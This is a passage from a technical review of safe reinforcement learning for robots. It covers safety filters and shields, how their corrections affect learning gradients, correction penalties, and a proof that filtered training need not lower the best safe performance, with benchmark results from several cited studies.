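The error can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the filter at the wall uses random replacement, and the robot earns more the faster it drives. When the policy proposes a safe speed, the robot drives at 0.62 m/s on average. When the policy proposes more than 0.8 m/s, the filter picks a random speed, and the average drops to 0.4 m/s. A learner that stores its proposals therefore records lower rewards on average for proposals above the limit, and it lowers its mean. A learner that stores executed speeds only has records between 0 and 0.8 m/s, where faster speeds earn more, so it raises its mean. The filter then replaces more of its proposals.

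Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore state that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can store either the proposed action or the executed one. They can learn from the executed action because the value Q(s, a) does not depend on who chose a, so a record of driving at 0.8 m/s is valid evidence about driving at 0.8 m/s even if the filter chose that speed. The learner can treat the filter's actions as expert demonstrations.

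But a record of executed actions doesn't show even an off-policy learner that its policy proposed something unsafe. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) describe a system in which a second policy takes over when a collision or other violation seems likely. They warn that a learner trained only on executed actions may keep making the same unsafe proposals, because its data don't show that the other policy produced the results. They therefore train the task policy on its own proposals, and train the safety critic, which estimates the risk of a violation, on the executed actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) raises a similar concern that when a fallback controller takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

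*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also trains different parts of the system on different data. It trains a humanoid robot with PPO, which learns from the proposed actions, while the safety critic and the filter learn off-policy from stored past experience. A designer can log both the proposed and the executed action at every step and give each part the one it needs.

### The benchmark and what came after it

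Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods and four records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The five learners were TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy methods for continuous actions; DQN, an off-policy method for discrete actions; and PPO in continuous and discrete versions. They trained each combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the filters used the same safe set, so differences in the results came from how the filters intervened.

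None of the filtered learners violated the safety limits during or after training. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned the highest reward on the quadrotor. It also intervened less than projection with every algorithm when the learners stored the actions they proposed. With SAC, for example, the trained policy needed a correction in 52 per cent of steps under projection and 5 per cent under random replacement. But projection earned more than random replacement with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3.

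The choice of record mattered most for PPO. The table gives the percentage of steps after training in which the filter intervened, for the quadrotor with random replacement.

| Learner | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous (on-policy) | 23 | 10 | 86 | 41 |
| PPO, discrete (on-policy) | 2 | 0 | 82 | 32 |
| TD3 (off-policy) | 12 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
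| SAC (off-policy) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DQN (off-policy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions of PPO did badly when they stored executed actions, as the wall example suggests, while the off-policy learners were hardly affected or did slightly better. Storing executed actions did less harm with projection. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change. A projected action is close to the proposed one, so the policy could plausibly have chosen it.

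Averaged over all algorithms, recording the proposed action with a correction penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller, citing higher intervention rates and a more complex implementation. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the filter still needed a backup. Projection also puts the robot at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain for the next step.

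This advice is still influential. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that replacement performs best. But both tasks involve keeping a machine balanced, not finding a way around obstacles. Later experiments with obstacles had different results.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tests improved forms of continuous masking on a task in which an agent must get past an obstacle to a goal. In ten example runs after training, the masked agents reached the goal safely. The agents trained with replacement never reached it in their ten runs, although they often had during training. The paper attributes this drop in performance to the switch from random to deterministic actions at deployment. Ten runs are a small sample, but they show that an agent can succeed in training because of randomness that is absent at deployment.

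Markgraf and colleagues tested projection on four tasks, including navigation among obstacles. With TD3, they had no convergence problems when they treated the filter as part of the environment. When they treated it as part of the policy, several runs failed to converge, and they fixed this by adding a term that discouraged large corrections. With that term, treating the filter as part of the policy worked at least as well as treating it as part of the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation. The weakness that Krasowski and colleagues found therefore seems to come largely from how the learner handles projection, which designers can correct.

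Markgraf and colleagues also qualify the advice on penalties. With A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, a correction penalty helped a great deal in the two balancing tasks and a little in an energy-management task, but it slightly reduced performance in navigation. The shortest path there runs close to the obstacles, so avoiding the filter's corrections partly conflicts with reaching the goal quickly.

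### Experience without collisions

A working filter prevents collisions, so the data contains none, whichever action the learner records. An unfiltered robot that drives into a wall at 1.2 m/s stores the crash and a reward of −10. A filtered robot has no such records, so it can only estimate what would happen without the filter by extrapolating from safe driving.

Never observing a crash probably does no harm if the filter is always present, because the learner never needs to know the penalty for one. A learner that stores its proposed actions also has evidence of what the filter did with the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues apply a theorem by Oh and colleagues to show that with a least restrictive filter, the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any safe policy.

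A learner that stores executed actions can also avoid relying on the missing data. For masked Q-learning, Krasowski and colleagues take the maximum in the learning target only over actions that the filter has verified as safe:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b \,\in\, A_{\text{verified}}(s')} Q(s', b)$$

The estimates for unsafe actions may be badly wrong, but they never enter the target. In the benchmark, filtered learners converged about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, perhaps because they had fewer actions to explore. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves.

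If the maximum covers all speeds, extrapolation can distort the learning. The robot at the wall earns from 0 to 0.08 points per step as its speed rises from 0 to 0.8 m/s. A neural network that extends this trend will predict 0.2 points for 2 m/s, and the algorithm will use that inflated value to update the values of earlier states. An unfiltered robot would eventually try 2 m/s, which would reveal the error. The filter prevents this, so if the learner stores only executed actions, the error can persist and the policy can keep proposing 2 m/s, although the robot stays safe.

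The gap is more serious if the filter depends on what the robot learns. A learned safety critic has to recognise unsafe actions, so it needs examples of them or of actions close to them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the problem for a robot that handles a bag. If the data come only from a cautious policy, the robot may never grasp the bag. The critic then has to evaluate grasping and dragging at deployment after training on few examples of either.

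Zhang and colleagues measured a related effect. During training, they sometimes let a backup policy that aims only to minimise harm control the robot, and they store the results for the safety critic. When they used only data from the filtered task policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 per cent to about 84 per cent in a task where a point mass must stay within bounds, and from 100 to about 98 per cent in a simulated driving task. The 84 per cent figure is an average of three training runs, which varied so much that a single bad run could explain the drop. Still, both results suggest that a safety critic needs more varied experience than the filtered policy provides.

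Zhang and colleagues' filter changes almost nothing at first, so the robot can violate the limits early in training, and the stored data retain those violations for later use. They trained in simulation, where this is acceptable. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead give the safety critic a set of recorded violations before the robot starts to learn its task. People can stage these violations under supervision or take them from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. The examples need to show some of the ways the robot can fail, but they don't need to show it succeeding at anything.

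## How corrections weaken the learning signal

Many filters move an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action, so different proposals can have identical results, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. When the robot is 0.8 m from the wall and the filter limits its approach to 0.8 m/s, it drives at 0.8 m/s whether its policy proposes 0.9, 1.2 or 3.0 m/s. All three lead to the same next state and give the same return. Suppose the best speed is 0.5 m/s, because the robot has to turn into a doorway just before the wall. A learner that proposes 1.2 m/s and then tries 1.1 or 1.3 m/s gets the same result each time, so it gets no signal that slowing down would help.

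If the robot can also move sideways, only part of the signal disappears. With actions written as (speed towards the wall, sideways speed), the filter reduces both (1.2, 0.5) and (3.0, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.5). The learner can still learn whether a different sideways speed would be better. In a corner with both walls 0.8 m away, the filter reduces both (1.2, 1.5) and (3.0, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.8), so the learner gets no signal about either speed.

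### Two ways to lose the gradient

The problem is clearest for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. The policy μ outputs a single action for each state, and its parameters θ are the weights of a neural network. To increase the expected return J, the algorithm changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big]$$

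The first factor is how the action changes with the weights, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with the action. If the critic's estimate is higher for a slightly slower speed, the algorithm adjusts the weights to slow the robot down.

Suppose that driving at speed v near the wall has a value of −(v − 0.5)², which is highest at 0.5 m/s. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposals, and the correct estimate is

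$$Q_{\text{env}}(a) = -\big(\min(a,\,0.8) - 0.5\big)^2$$

This value is −0.09 for every proposal above 0.8 m/s, so the critic's slope is zero there and the policy stays at 1.2 m/s.

If the designer treats the filter as part of the policy, the critic estimates the value of executed speeds. Its slope at 0.8 m/s is −0.6, which correctly indicates that slowing down would help. But the update now has a third factor, the response of the executed action u = φ(s, a) to the proposed action a:

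$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a \phi(s,a)\;\nabla_u Q(s,u)\big]$$

The slope of the filter is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so it multiplies the useful −0.6 by zero. For the robot that can also move sideways, the slope becomes a Jacobian matrix, which shows how each executed speed responds to each proposed one:

$$\nabla_a \phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

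Markgraf and colleagues call this matrix rank-deficient because it has rank 1 rather than the full rank of 2. It removes from the learning signal everything the critic has learned about the speed towards the wall.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) were the first to describe this second form, in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, and called it the zero-gradient problem. They expect it to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals are likely to lie far outside the safe range.

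Both arrangements nevertheless have the same optimal values. Every policy in the filtered environment corresponds to a safe policy that behaves identically, and any safe policy behaves the same in the filtered environment because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged.

When the filter blocks a direction, its slope is exactly zero, but a learned critic is rarely flat in practice. A neural network tends to round off the corner at 0.8 m/s, which can leave a slight slope in the right direction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

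### When the update ignores the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that leaving the filter's slope out of the update generally biases the gradient of a deterministic policy, even though it avoids multiplying by zero. For example, suppose that increasing one weight raises the proposed speeds towards the wall and sideways by equal amounts. The critic assigns +2 to extra speed towards the wall and −1 to extra sideways speed. An update that omits the slope adds these to get +1 and increases the weight. But the filter blocks any extra speed towards the wall, so the true effect is −1, and the update makes the robot's behaviour worse.

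Gros and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying the critic's slope by a matrix that removes the blocked directions. For flat limits, this is the rank-deficient matrix described above, so the correct gradient suffers from aliasing. In the doorway example, the biased update would have used the slope of −0.6 and slowed the robot down, but only because the best speed happened to be below the limit.

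Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, tested a related mistake. They trained a TD3 critic on executed actions, then updated the policy using the critic's slope at the proposed action, where the critic had no data. On a simulated two-joint arm with a limit on its combined torque, this learner's average reward was −4.7, compared with 17.8 for a learner whose critic was trained on proposed actions. The benchmark's limits restrict the robot's motors rather than filter out collisions, but the learning problem is the same.

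Q-learning has a different problem, which is that the safe action closest to the best-rated one may not be the best safe action. Suppose a gate is closing, and a robot could get through at 2.0 m/s. If a filter reduces its speed to 0.8 m/s, the robot arrives too late and has to back out, so waiting would have been better. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the best-rated action directly from the safe ones, with no projection afterwards.

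### Policies that sample their actions

A stochastic policy draws its actions at random, and projection piles many of its proposals onto a single action. In the earlier wall example, three quarters of them end up at exactly 0.8 m/s, so the executed speeds have no ordinary probability density there for the update to adjust. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid the problem by using the probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the executed action, which is how much better its result is than the critic's estimate for the state:

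$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,u)\big]$$

This estimate is unbiased and does not need the slope of the filter.

Some algorithms, such as A2C, produce the same updates whether the filter belongs to the policy or the environment. Their critic estimates only the value of each state, and they compute advantages from rewards and state values. Because the critic never receives an action, the filter's placement doesn't affect its estimates. The rewards, the states and the probabilities of the proposals are also the same in both versions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if both versions start with the same weights, every later update is identical.

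Sampling reduces aliasing but doesn't remove it. When proposed speeds have a mean of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, about one in eleven falls below 0.8 m/s, and the learner can discover from these that slower speeds earn more reward. If the mean is 2.0 m/s with the same standard deviation, almost no proposals fall below 0.8 m/s.

The aliased proposals also add noise. If the mean is 1.0 m/s, a proposal of 0.9 m/s that does well pulls the mean down, and a proposal of 1.6 m/s that does equally well pulls it up, even though the robot drove at 0.8 m/s both times. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) removes this noise for actions clipped to a fixed range. Its update treats all proposals beyond a limit as one event and uses the total probability of that event. In the wall example, 0.9 and 1.6 m/s would both pull the mean up by the same amount. Fujita and Maeda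 prove that the gradient estimate remains unbiased and has lower variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a larger class of distributions. However, reducing the noise does not help a learner whose proposals all fall beyond the limit, since it still has nothing to compare them with.

### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor steady, steering a point mass to a goal past three obstacles, with at least one always between the start and the goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each combination seven times and tested each trained policy from ten random seeds. A2C gave the same results in both arrangements, as the proof predicts. The table shows the average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. Each of the three improved versions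 has a weight that sets the strength of the remedy, and the table uses the best of the four weights tested.

| TD3 version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Filter in environment, correction penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Filter in policy, added loss term | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
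| Filter in policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. This fits the expectation that a zero slope in the filter does more harm than an imperfectly flat critic. With a remedy, this placement had the best average on three of the four tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the versions with a remedy, because each had four chances to do well and the versions without one had a single chance. Results also varied widely between tests, and the best navigation average, −26.1, has a standard deviation of about 18.

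Kasaura and colleagues also found that placing the filter in the environment was a good baseline, particularly with a penalty. Placing it in the policy took much longer to compute and did not perform significantly better. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still places the filter in the policy, as a final layer, and passes gradients through it.

### How a penalty restores the slope

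The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is the correction penalty, which one of the four learning records in the previous section includes. In its squared form, the reward becomes

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert^2$$

where the weight w sets the size of the penalty. For a proposal of 1.2 m/s at the wall, the correction is 0.4 m/s and the penalty is 0.16w. The executed speed stays at 0.8 m/s if the proposal changes slightly, so the slope of the penalised reward comes from the penalty alone:

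$$\frac{d}{da}\big[-w\,(a-0.8)^2\big] = -2w\,(a-0.8) = -0.8\,w \quad \text{at } a = 1.2$$

The critic is no longer flat, and its slope pushes the algorithm toward proposing lower speeds. The slope is steeper for proposals further from safe, and at 3.0 m/s it is −4.4w. A constant penalty would make 1.2 and 3.0 m/s equally bad and leave the slope at zero, so it can help only a learner whose exploration sometimes reaches safe speeds.

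The pull weakens near the 0.8 m/s limit and is only −0.2w at 0.9 m/s. With a perfect critic and very small updates, the proposal would approach the limit without crossing it. In practice, the critic smooths the corner and updates are larger, so the proposal can cross into the safe range. There, the critic's slope comes from the task again and leads the policy towards 0.5 m/s.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns to account for future corrections. A robot that races towards the wall from 3 m away may need no correction now but many in the next second, so a critic trained with the penalty assigns a lower value to racing.

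The benefit of a penalty can be large. With A2C on the pendulum, a penalty with w = 0.5 raised the average return from −177 to −25 and reduced interventions per episode from 170 to fewer than one. With TD3 on the quadrotor, the strongest penalty cut interventions from 194 to 46. In ten of twelve constrained tasks in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark, a penalty proportional to the violation raised the average reward of TD3 with a critic trained on proposals, although many of the gains were small.

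### What the penalty costs

With a correction penalty, the learner no longer maximises task performance alone. In principle this need not lower the best achievable return, because a policy that always proposes the action the filter would have executed incurs no penalty and behaves just as well. But a learner that explores cannot be so precise, so the penalty discourages good actions close to the safety boundary.

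Suppose the robot at the wall earns one point per metre, so that 0.8 m/s is the best safe speed. Its proposed speeds have a fixed standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and each step lasts 0.1 s. Without a penalty, the learner does best by raising its mean well above the limit, and the robot drives at 0.8 m/s almost all the time. If only the current step counts, a penalty with w = 0.1 makes a mean of about 0.91 m/s optimal, and the robot averages 0.73 m/s. With w = 1, the best mean falls to about 0.57 m/s and the average speed to 0.53 m/s. The robot then drives a third slower than it safely could, to avoid corrections that would have been harmless.

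Markgraf and colleagues' experiments show how sensitive learning can be to the weight. The table gives average returns with the filter in the environment.

| Weight w | Navigation, A2C | Pendulum, A2C | Pendulum, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −19.5 | −177.1 | −11.5 |
| 0.1 | −22.0 | −32.9 | −13.2 |
| 0.5 | −41.3 | −24.6 | −29.3 |
| 1.0 | −50.2 | −114.2 | −23.3 |
| 2.0 | −56.1 | −156.4 | −45.5 |

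In navigation, where avoiding corrections conflicts with taking the shortest path, every increase in the penalty weight lowered the return. The number of interventions per episode also rose, from 57 without a penalty to 100 with the two largest weights. One possible reason is that a squared penalty is very small for small corrections, so a robot can lower its total penalty while the filter corrects it more often. The pendulum results show that a penalty can also hurt when safety and the task are well aligned. A2C needed some penalty to learn to balance, but large penalties removed most of the gain. TD3 learned to balance without a penalty, and its average return was lower at every weight tested.

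Collision penalties create a similar conflict. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated arm without a filter to reach targets near an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With 1,000 points, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. A correction penalty is safer to tune because a poor choice lowers performance, but the filter still prevents collisions.

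### Changing the policy's update instead

A reward penalty does not solve the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because the filter's zero slope still multiplies whatever the critic has learned. Designers can instead add a term to the loss, the quantity that the policy's update reduces. This term is commonly w times the squared correction. At 1.2 m/s it produces the same pull of 0.8w towards the limit, but it acts directly on the proposal, bypassing the critic and the filter's slope.

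The loss term leaves the reward unchanged, so the critic still estimates performance on the task alone. But the term reflects only the correction at the current step. It also falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, so it can bring a proposal to 0.8 m/s but not to 0.5 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposal. The update subtracts this network's slope, so the policy can respond to later corrections and move further inside the safe set.

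The better remedy for TD3 depended on where the best actions lay. The penalty critic did better in balancing and energy management, where the best action is often well inside the safe set. The loss term did better in navigation, where the best safe actions tend to be on the edge of that set. For A2C on the pendulum, the loss term was also far less sensitive to its weight, with the average return staying between about −7 and −8 at all four settings. On the quadrotor, however, A2C did better with a reward penalty, and in navigation the loss term lowered A2C's return just as the penalty did.

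Other methods change how the policy receives its learning signal. Pham and colleagues make one update for the proposed action, with a penalty, and another for the executed action. Lin and colleagues search the safe set for an action that the critic rates as an improvement, then train the policy to output it, so the update doesn't use the filter's slope. In Kasaura and colleagues' tests, Lin's method gave the best results of the TD3 versions on the two-joint arm, but it had no clear advantage on the walking and running robots and took considerably longer to compute.

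A filter can also map different proposals to different safe actions. Kasaura and colleagues propose "radial squashing", which compresses all proposals towards the centre of the safe range. If the safe speeds run from −2 to 0.8 m/s, a proposal of 1.2 m/s becomes about 0.60 m/s and one of 3.0 m/s becomes 0.78 m/s. The slope never reaches zero, but the mapping also changes safe proposals, turning 0.5 m/s into 0.32 m/s. The learner has to compensate for this, and SAC with radial squashing did badly under two of the arm's torque limits.

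Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid altering safe proposals by using a softer projection only during training. It balances the distance from the proposal against the violation of the limit. For an unsafe proposal a at the wall, the result is

$$\tilde a = \frac{a + 0.8\,\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

where κ sets how strongly violations count. With κ = 4, a proposal of 1.2 m/s becomes 0.88 m/s and one of 3.0 m/s becomes 1.24 m/s. The slope is 1/(1 + κ), or 0.2, so the learner keeps a fifth of the signal. These speeds still exceed the limit, so the exact filter corrects them again before the robot moves. The policy samples its proposals around the softened action, and the learner uses the probability of the sampled proposal with the reward for the executed action, much as Gros and colleagues recommend.

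Li and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots that carry an object together through gates, corridors and a maze. A single filter checks the robots' joint action, so one robot's proposed action can change the corrections to the others.

| Training method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Exact filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
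| Exact filter and soft projection in training | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |

The exact filter that produced the executed actions was the same in both filtered versions, so the recovery in success suggests that much of the loss came from how the robots learned, not from what the filter allowed them to do. The soft projection also reduced corrections by 85 per cent during training, partly because it moves proposals closer to the limit before the exact filter acts. When Li and colleagues removed the soft projection and tested the policies as they would run in deployment, the average correction was 38 per cent lower, at 0.13 instead of 0.21. The robots had learned to respect some of the limits themselves but still relied on the exact filter for the rest.

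## Whether filtered training lowers the best attainable performance

A safety filter restricts the actions a learner can take, so many researchers expect it to lower performance. A robot that can never try certain actions may never learn where they lead, and may end up with a worse policy than one trained without a filter. Gros and colleagues raised a version of this concern about filters that project actions, since an algorithm that ignores the projection may not find the best safe policy. A policy trained without accounting for its filter can also keep proposing unsafe actions, making the robot oscillate between its own plan and the filter's corrections.

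Oh and colleagues prove that, under four premises, filtering need not lower final performance relative to the best policy that never fails. Any working filter would prevent a robot from saving time by scraping along a wall, but this does not count as a loss because the comparison policy cannot scrape the wall either.

### The theorem

The proof treats the filter as part of the world. If P gives the probability of each next state and r the reward, the filtered environment has the same discount factor but replaces both functions:

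$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big)$$

Its states are those in the maximal safe set Ω*, and its actions are the ones the learner proposes, before the filter changes any of them. If the filter turns 1.2 m/s into 0.8 m/s, then the action "1.2 m/s" moves the robot at 0.8 m/s. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that stores its proposed actions.

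| Premise | Meaning | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starts | Every training episode begins in the maximal safe set | A simulator resets the robot to a random position and speed |
| Stationary world | An action in a given state always has the same reward and the same probabilities of outcomes | Other robots change their behaviour as they learn |
| Bounded rewards | No reward is larger than some fixed size | A reward of one divided by the distance to the goal |
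| Perfect, unchanging filter | The filter is least restrictive and always treats a proposal in a given state the same way | The filter demands too wide a margin, or engineers retrain it during learning |

Three conclusions follow. The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm produces. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge in stationary environments also converges in the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy's return in the real world.

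The safety claim follows from the definition of a safe set, since the robot starts inside the set and the filter executes only actions that keep it there. The filtered environment is itself a stationary decision process with bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply to it unchanged.

The optimality claim rests on the fact that the filter never removes a safe action. Suppose that in some state the robot can safely drive at 0.4 or 0.8 m/s, which lead to returns of 5 and 7, and that the filter turns 1.2 m/s into 0.8 m/s. The learner has three proposals worth 5, 7 and 7, while a safe policy has two actions worth 5 and 7. The best value is 7 either way, because the extra proposal only duplicates a safe action. In general, for any estimate V of the value of later states,

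$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big\}$$

where s′ is drawn according to the action that the robot actually executes. The best achievable values must satisfy this kind of equation in every state. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, only one bounded set of values does, so the best return is the same in both problems. Oh and colleagues also show that no policy can be certain of avoiding failure from a state outside Ω*, which means that the comparison leaves out no safe policy.

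The convergence claim depends on the convergence proof for the algorithm in question. Such proofs have conditions, for example that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and Oh and colleagues note that these conditions must also hold in the filtered environment. Q-learning with a table of values has such a proof, but methods that use deep networks, as most robot learning does, generally do not.

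Earlier work established parts of this result. Alshiekh and colleagues argued in 2017 that a shield and its environment together form an ordinary decision process, so algorithms that converge in such processes still converge with a shield. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall proved that a shield can preserve the best safe return in worlds with finitely many states and known safety-relevant probabilities. Their result also covers rules that tolerate some risk. The agent has a risk allowance and chooses an allowance for each possible next state, so that the average, weighted by probability, matches the current one. With an allowance of 5 per cent, and an action that leads to state A nine times in ten and to state B otherwise, it could assign 2 per cent to A and 32 per cent to B, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5. This prevents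 the agent from taking the full permitted risk again at every step. Oh and colleagues require the risk to be zero, but their theorem extends to continuous states and actions.

### Tests in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In Goal, a simulated car with two driven wheels must reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, the car earns more reward the faster it drives along the edge of a circle, again inside a wall. Exact reachability methods are impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations contain 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle. Oh and colleagues therefore used two million simulated steps to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value.

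They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter executes a proposed action if the network classifies it as safe and otherwise switches to the fallback. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the proposal only if the car can come to rest without a violation. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC) with each filter and, for comparison, without a filter but with each violation ending the episode. They also trained constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep expected violations within a budget. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

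| Method | Violations in training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Similar to unfiltered SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Similar to unfiltered SAC | Similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Similar to both filtered versions | Below the rollout-based filter |
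| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower, but catches up with longer training | Very low, but reaches unfiltered SAC's level with longer training |

The zero in the first row covers only the training of the task policy and excludes the two million steps that produced the fallback. The value-based filter let some violations through because its network is an approximation.

The returns fit the theorem but are weak evidence for it. In Circle, unfiltered SAC did worse than the learner with the rollout-based filter because it levelled off below the best policy. Filtering cannot have raised the best attainable return, since an unfiltered learner could also adopt any safe policy. The filtered learners may also have levelled off too low, but the experiment has no independent figure for the best safe return to compare them with.

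Zhang and colleagues tested filtered training on a problem for which they could work out the best safe controller analytically. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward increases as it approaches targets two units out. The best safe controller has an average return of −219.37, and PPO trained through an exact filter reached −219.40. This is close to a direct confirmation that filtered training does not lower the best attainable performance, although the problem has only two state variables.

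### A gap that the filter closes

The premise of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet, and a conservative filter can lower the best attainable return permanently. Suppose a robot 1.0 m wide has to pass through a gap 1.2 m wide. If it drives through the middle, it has 0.10 m to spare on each side. A filter that demands 0.15 m on each side requires a gap of 1.3 m, so it blocks every attempt. The route through the gap takes 10 steps and the way round takes 16. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95, the best return falls from

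$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

The robot loses about a quarter of its return, and more training will not recover it. The learner may still converge, but only to the best policy that the filter permits. The proof above still holds if permitted actions replace safe ones, provided that the filter leaves every permitted action unchanged. A conservative filter therefore lowers the best attainable return by the difference between the returns of the best safe policy and the best permitted one.

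That difference need not grow smoothly with the margin. In this example, a margin of 0.09 m does not lower the return, while a margin of 0.11 m lowers it as much as 0.15 m does, because both close the gap. The difference also depends on the layout and the discount factor. If there were no way round, the return would fall to zero, and if the gap were not on the shortest route, closing it would have no effect on the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same detour lowers the return by only 6 per cent.

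Whether 0.15 m is too much also depends on the robot. If it can drift sideways by up to 0.12 m, the gap is unsafe, and a least restrictive filter would block it too. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to environments whose probabilities are uncertain. Its shield allows exactly those policies that meet the safety rule under the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The shield is cautious when there are few samples, but in the experiments the return recovered as the number of samples grew. Some of the performance lost to a conservative filter therefore comes from limited knowledge of the environment, and better measurements can reduce that loss.

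Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder filter on the point that moves along a line, training PPO through a barrier filter that ignores the limit on acceleration. With a barrier rate of 0.5, the filter was too cautious, and the average return was −241.39, about 10 per cent worse than the best safe controller. With a barrier rate of 3, the filter was ineffective, and the average return of −187.46 beat the best safe controller only because the point broke the safety limit in every episode.

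### Starts, rewards and filters that change

The other premises are easier to satisfy when one robot learns alone. Rewards in robotics are usually bounded by design, but ensuring safe starts in simulation takes some care. When Zhang and colleagues drew the point's starting position and speed at random, no actions could keep it safe from 350 of the 4,096 starts, and the theorem does not cover those episodes.

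A filter that changes during training breaks the last premise, because the same proposal can then have different results at different times. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a shield to pick its substitute action at random, but the probabilities must stay constant. *RECREG* (2026) relaxes this requirement for Q-learning. It proves that the learner still reaches the best safe values under a changing shield if the shield's errors vanish over time and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Engineers can therefore improve a filter while the robot learns, as long as the filter eventually makes the right decisions. If it instead settles on a margin of 0.15 m at the gap, the robot is still left with a return of 0.44.

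### When the other agents are learning too

When several agents learn at once, their changing behaviour breaks the premise of a stationary world, even if a filter checks their joint action. With two robots, what happens when robot 1 proposes a₁ depends on what robot 2 proposes:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\; P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s, a_1, a_2)\big)$$

The physics P and the filter φ stay fixed, but robot 2's policy π₂ changes with every update, so robot 1's environment changes too.

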